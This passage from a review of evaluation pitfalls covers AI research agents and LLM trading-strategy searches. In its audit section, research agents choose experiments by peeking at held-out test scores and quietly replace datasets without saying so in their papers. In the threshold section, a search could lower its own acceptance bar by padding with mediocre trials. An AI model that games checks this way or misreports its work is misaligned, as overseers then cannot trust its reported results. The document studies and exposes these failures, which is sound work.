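Controlling statistically for the rest of the text is also difficult, because a detailed numerical representation of a comment reveals whether the comment contains the target feature. Comments with the same representation then never differ in the feature, so there is nothing to compare. A cruder representation avoids this problem but misses some of the unwanted changes. Feldman and colleagues remove the part of the representation that indicates the target feature and control for the remainder. In simulations that combined real texts with invented outcomes, this gave more accurate estimates than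 controlling for the full representation. But if comments always become longer as they become more polite, no adjustment of this kind can separate the effects of politeness and length.

The features most strongly associated with an outcome are often not the ones that change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this on features inside language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* In one example, a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, but their broader results agree with it. Predictions based on statistical association got the direction of the change right in only 17 to 35 percent of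 cases with a measurable effect.

Predictions based on gradients, which calculate how a small internal change would affect the output, were right in 91 to 97 percent of cases. The figure for association may be low partly because that method uses only the last word, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the sentence. Researchers can use gradients only for a system whose internal calculations they can inspect, so for a rule about human readers or voters they would have to run the experiment.

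### Data from another source

Data from a second source can expose a confounded rule without an experiment if the third factor is related to the feature differently there. Suppose another school teaches students to write concisely, so only 100 of its 500 strong essays are long, compared with 400 of its 500 weak ones. If it grades the same way as the first school, long essays get high grades 32 percent of the time and short ones 68 percent. Data from a school with the same habits as the first would support the rule, so researchers need some idea of which third factor to vary. A rule can also fail on the second source without being confounded, because a feature may matter in one place and not in another.

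A new source may not expose a biased judge either. In the study by Yang and Shi, the misleading ratings also rose on HPOBench, which was not used in the optimization.

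## Audits of systems in use

Researchers designed the experiments above to isolate particular failures. Audits instead examine systems that people already use to write research papers or look for trading rules, and compare what the systems reported with what they tried.

### Research agents that can see the test results

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 are open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects, from planning the experiments to writing the paper. Each runs many experiments and chooses which ones to develop and report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines whether test results influence this choice. Test results should not influence it, because test data is supposed to be held out.

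The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects rows of colored shapes, a task the team invented so that no model could have seen it in training. From each project's log, the team took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of the results with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A procedure that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both versions. The team used 20 projects for each system and repeated the choice ten times per project in each version.

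| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

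When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score about half the time. Agent Laboratory gave test scores less weight, but reversing them still changed many of its choices. Repeated choices within a project are not independent, so the 200 choices in each column carry less information than 200 independent choices would. The shifts are too large for this to explain them.

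The audit does not measure how much choosing by test score inflates published results. Validation and test scores usually agree, and when they do, seeing the test scores changes few choices. Suppose a system picks the experiment with the best test score from five that each have a true accuracy of 80 percent. With 10,000 test examples, as in this audit, the winning score is too high by about half a percentage point on average. With 200 examples, the average error is 3.3 points. AIRA2's hidden evaluation avoids this problem by keeping separate data for the final choice.

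Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one without saying so in their papers. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy on a task where randomly flipped labels should have limited accuracy to 70 or 80 percent. When it could see the record score for each benchmark, it chose from the easiest of five difficulty groups 47 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the scores were hidden.

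Selective reporting of the best test results is hard to detect from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues used another language model to identify projects that had done this. Given only the paper, it caught 32 percent of them and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the others. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent.

### How analysts score a trading rule

Selection is a bigger problem in trading research, where real effects are small and a program can test thousands of rules on the same price history. A trading rule is a hypothesis about prices, for example that stocks will recover if they fell sharply last month. Analysts score it with a backtest, which calculates what the rule would have earned in the past.

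The usual selection statistic is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of the returns. If a strategy earns an average of 0.05 percent a day more than the safe asset and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of 0.79.

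The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. With four years of data it is 0.5, so the best of 100 independent worthless strategies will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.25 on average. This is the winner's curse again, and Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for it. The correction first estimates the best ratio that luck alone would produce:

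SR₀ = √V × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ]

Here N is the number of strategies tried, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 100 strategies, the part in square brackets is about 2.5. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* then measures how far the winner's ratio, SR, exceeds this threshold:

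DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR² / 4) )

T is the number of returns. γ₃ is their skewness, which measures how lopsided they are, and γ₄ is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. SR and SR₀ must refer to the same period as the returns, such as a day. The result is between 0 and 1, and analysts usually require at least 0.95.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) measures whether choosing the strategy with the best backtest helps at all. Calculating it requires the full series of returns for every strategy tried, over the same dates. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that divides the dates into blocks, usually 16, and considers every way of choosing eight of them, which gives 12,870 splits. For each split, the procedure finds the best strategy on the chosen eight blocks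 and checks its rank on the other eight. The PBO is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks.

Bailey and colleagues tested the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) on two artificial price series, searching 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on each. The first series was a random walk, and the best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The second had a real monthly pattern, and the best version had a ratio of 1.54. The two ratios are similar, but the PBO was 55 percent for the random series and 13 percent for the series with the pattern. They suggest rejecting a search whose PBO is above 5 percent, which would reject both searches, including the one on the series with a real pattern.

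Both measures depend on a complete record of the search. Leaving out failed strategies makes the PBO too low. Adding hopeless ones also distorts it, because the winner then outranks them easily. When a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only its final strategy.

### A hundred strategies, none certified

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies by combining approved inputs, such as recent price changes and trading volume. A program tests each strategy with realistic trading costs and automatically logs the result. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 searched for strategies in data on 453 large US stocks from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay held back the data from 2022 to 2025 for a later check.

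After 102 trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 from holding the stocks. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. With five years of data the standard error is about 0.45, so the strategy was 1.07 standard errors above the threshold. This gives a deflated ratio of 0.86, below the 0.95 needed to pass. On the later data its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7 percent over four years, compared with 40.8 percent from holding the stocks.

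The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) for this search was only 1 percent, because the selected strategy still ranked well among candidates that mostly lost money. Gençay included every logged strategy in the calculation, so weak proposals may have made the PBO misleadingly low.

Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with the same procedure. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 during the search and −0.33 afterward. Gençay also ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, each with 18 trials. All five winners gained 26 to 33 percent on the later data, but their deflated Sharpe ratios were only between 0.15 and 0.29. The five results are not independent because the searches used the same stocks and years, and three of the winners were almost identical. Their Sharpe ratios on the later data, 0.59 to 0.70, were about the same as the 0.67 from holding an S&P 500 index fund.

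The strategies may still have had value, because the test is very strict. The 1.69 strategy would have passed a Bonferroni correction. Its ratio is 3.8 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.00008, or 0.008 after multiplying by 102. The deflated ratio is harder to pass because it requires good evidence that the true ratio is above the best result expected from luck. In this search, a strategy needed a measured ratio of about 1.95 to pass. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 would reach that in only about 2 percent of five-year periods.

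The fall on later data is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.18 runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy could be a losing one or a very good one. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data for its estimated ratio to be, on average, two standard errors above zero. Even then, the estimate would fall short of that threshold about half the time.

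Gençay also uses "certified" for a second test, in which the confidence interval on later data must exclude zero. The S&P 500 fund and an equal investment in 39 funds both passed this test over a nine-year period, so it can detect a strong, steady return. A language model's strategy built from those funds did not pass. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.37 during the search and −0.23 afterward. A strategy with random weights gained 23 percent over the same nine years, so a profit on later data is weak evidence of skill.

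Short test periods can make the deflated Sharpe ratio test almost impossible to pass. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the log held 545 trials and the test period lasted 139 days. The threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and a strategy would have needed an annualized ratio above 6 to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95. Most of the other trials had measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the right value of N, the number of trials, was also debatable.

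### Why these corrections miss leakage

Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the search data and 51.5 on the later data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Gençay reports that the strategy also passed the PBO check but does not give the figure.

The PBO and the deflated ratio both estimate how much of a result luck could explain, but this strategy did well because its input, a leaked column, predicted the returns in the dataset. The strategy would therefore rank first in nearly any split of the dates, which makes the PBO close to zero. The deflated ratio fails for a similar reason. With the spread of results in the GPT-4.1 search, it would take at least 10^1000 trials to raise the threshold to 34.7. A holdout does not help if it contains the same leaked column. Live trading would expose the strategy immediately, because the next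 day's return would not exist yet.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any analyst suspicious, but a smaller leak might go unnoticed. If leakage raised a mediocre strategy's Sharpe ratio to 2.5 in the GPT-4.1 search, that ratio would not look impossible, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.99.

Gençay's system prevents this kind of leakage by leaving future data out of the inputs the language model can choose. The model may still have learned in training which kinds of stocks did well in the test period.

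### When the correction becomes part of the search

Bailey and colleagues warn against using the PBO to guide a search and quote Strathern's version of Goodhart's law as the reason. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) studied a similar risk with the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold. In this follow-up, the system updates the threshold after every trial and accepts a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold.

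A search can lower this threshold by adding mediocre strategies. Each new trial raises N, which pushes the threshold up slightly, but a strategy with an average score also reduces the variance V, which pulls it down more. For a search that already has N trials, one more average trial changes the threshold by a proportion of approximately

−(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

Adding 30 average strategies to the earlier search's 102 trials would have lowered its threshold from 1.21 to about 1.10, even though the search would have been longer.

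Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average strategies into the logs of 12 real searches. When the search was still running at that point, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. A minimum variance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold can never go down eliminated it. The evidence that language models exploit the weakness themselves is slight. When GPT-4.1 saw the threshold, 69 percent of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65 percent when it saw only the ordinary scores. Each percentage is the median of only three searches.

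In 36 of 37 searches with a threshold, the system reported that it could not certify any strategy. In all 16 searches without one, it reported a strategy. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. No strategy in either group had an interval that excluded zero, so the threshold mainly changed what the system reported and did not lead to better strategies.

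The trials also overlapped heavily. By one measure, a hundred strategies contained only six to eight independent patterns of returns, which makes a threshold based on the full count too strict. Gençay kept the full count because otherwise a search could lower the threshold by producing copies. The study included no strategy known to be good, so it cannot show how many good strategies the system would reject. It also reused the earlier study's system and stock data, so it is not an independent replication.

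### A holdout that opens once

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a different system, which relies mainly on separate data for each stage. A language model proposes a trading rule in a fixed format, and trusted code tests it. The model cannot write code, so it cannot change how the system calculates a result.

The data is in chronological order. A rule must first pass every test on the discovery data, including tests for a profit after trading costs and a minimum number of trades. The system then sends up to three rules to the validation data, where it divides the 5 percent error level by the number of rules. The holdout can be used only once, and a person must explicitly ask to open it. The system writes a permanent receipt before opening the holdout, and a crash after that point still counts as its one use.

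The system also logs every proposal, rejection, crash and result. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so the codes no longer match if anyone edits or removes an entry. The system rejects near-copies of earlier rules before testing them, so they do not count as trials.

The best example of the holdout's value is a rule that a language model proposed in its thirteenth run. The rule was to sell insurance against same-day falls in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, but only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when the payment received was more than 10 percent of the largest possible payout.

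| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Profit per trade, as a share of the largest payout | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule passed every test in validation, where its Sharpe ratio was higher than in discovery although its profit per trade was lower. A system without a holdout would have accepted it. On the holdout, it passed eight of nine tests and made a small profit overall, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it.

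It is unclear how much of the drop came from selection. If the Sharpe ratios are annual figures, the standard error for a six-month holdout is about 1.4, so a true ratio of 2 would still be consistent with the result. The holdout also covers a later period, and selling this insurance may have become less profitable for everyone. Zhang tested only the winning rule on the holdout. Results for rejected rules or for a randomly chosen one would have helped separate the effect of selection from that of a change in the market.

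Zhang reports about two dozen searches, including the failures. One tested 232 simple rules on eight funds, and four passed the discovery stage. They included buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise. If opposite conditions both work, the condition is a spurious feature, and the profit came from holding funds while prices were rising. The three rules that reached validation all failed. In another search, only one of 138 hypotheses passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict, which is leakage that nobody had planted.

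Two findings passed all their tests. One is that stocks with a larger share of trading away from public exchanges tend to have lower returns afterward. The other is that a day's biggest losers tend to recover after a market-wide crash, although Zhang had registered the prediction that they would keep falling. The second finding therefore needs a new test with the prediction fixed in advance. Zhang developed the system and is the only author of the evaluation. Many of the searches also used short samples, such as 46 days of data from a prediction market, so some of the failures may be due to a lack of data.

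### A catalog with no failures

Selection can also happen after the testing is finished. In *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining*, Yufeng He (2026) examined a project in which language models wrote formulas for predicting which stocks would do well. The project released a catalog of 1,837 formulas and described it as a validation on later data. Every formula had a positive Sharpe ratio on that data, as if none of the patterns had reversed.

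Before saving the catalog, the program's code deleted every formula whose Sharpe ratio on the later data was zero or negative, so the absence of failures in the catalog is not evidence of how well the formulas worked. Of the 2,016 formulas in an intermediate file, 368 had negative ratios, and none of those 368 appeared in the catalog. Only 1,037 of the formulas in the catalog met the project's stated standard on the earlier data.

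The project's comparison of two system designs had a similar flaw. One design had an average Sharpe ratio of 2.23 and the other 2.43. The first figure was an average over all 67 formulas the system kept, while the second was an average of only the best result from each of 20 rounds. Taking the best of each round raises the average even if the two designs are equally good.

Yufeng He then tested a fixed list of 1,047 formulas from the project on 40 Chinese stocks in 2024 and 2025, and kept every result. For each formula, he measured the correlation between its ranking of the stocks and the ranking of their returns over the next five trading days. Of the 923 formulas with enough usable data, 671 had a positive average correlation and 252 a negative one. The median across formulas was 0.015, compared with 0.023 for ranking stocks by the number of shares traded, which requires no language model.

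These figures do not show that the formulas are worse than simple rules, because many formulas were missing data for some dates. The project had also screened the list on earlier data, and the records do not allow a comparison with unselected formulas. The test covers one market and a small set of stocks chosen for convenience.

Papers on trading with language models often report their methods incompletely. Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) reviewed 91 of them, 75 of which included a trading test. Half of those 75 deducted no trading costs, and only seven corrected a result for the number of strategies tried. Another 23 gave a number of trials, but 13 of them counted repeated runs of the same setup. Language models extracted these details from the papers, though a second, independent pass over 18 papers mostly agreed with the first. The papers came from a hand-picked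 collection, and Zhang sells research tools in this area.

Of the 51 papers whose test period might overlap with the model's training data, only one took any step to control for it. The median test period was 12 months. Among the 13 papers that stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. With one year of data, the best of 30 independent worthless strategies would reach 2.0 about half the time.
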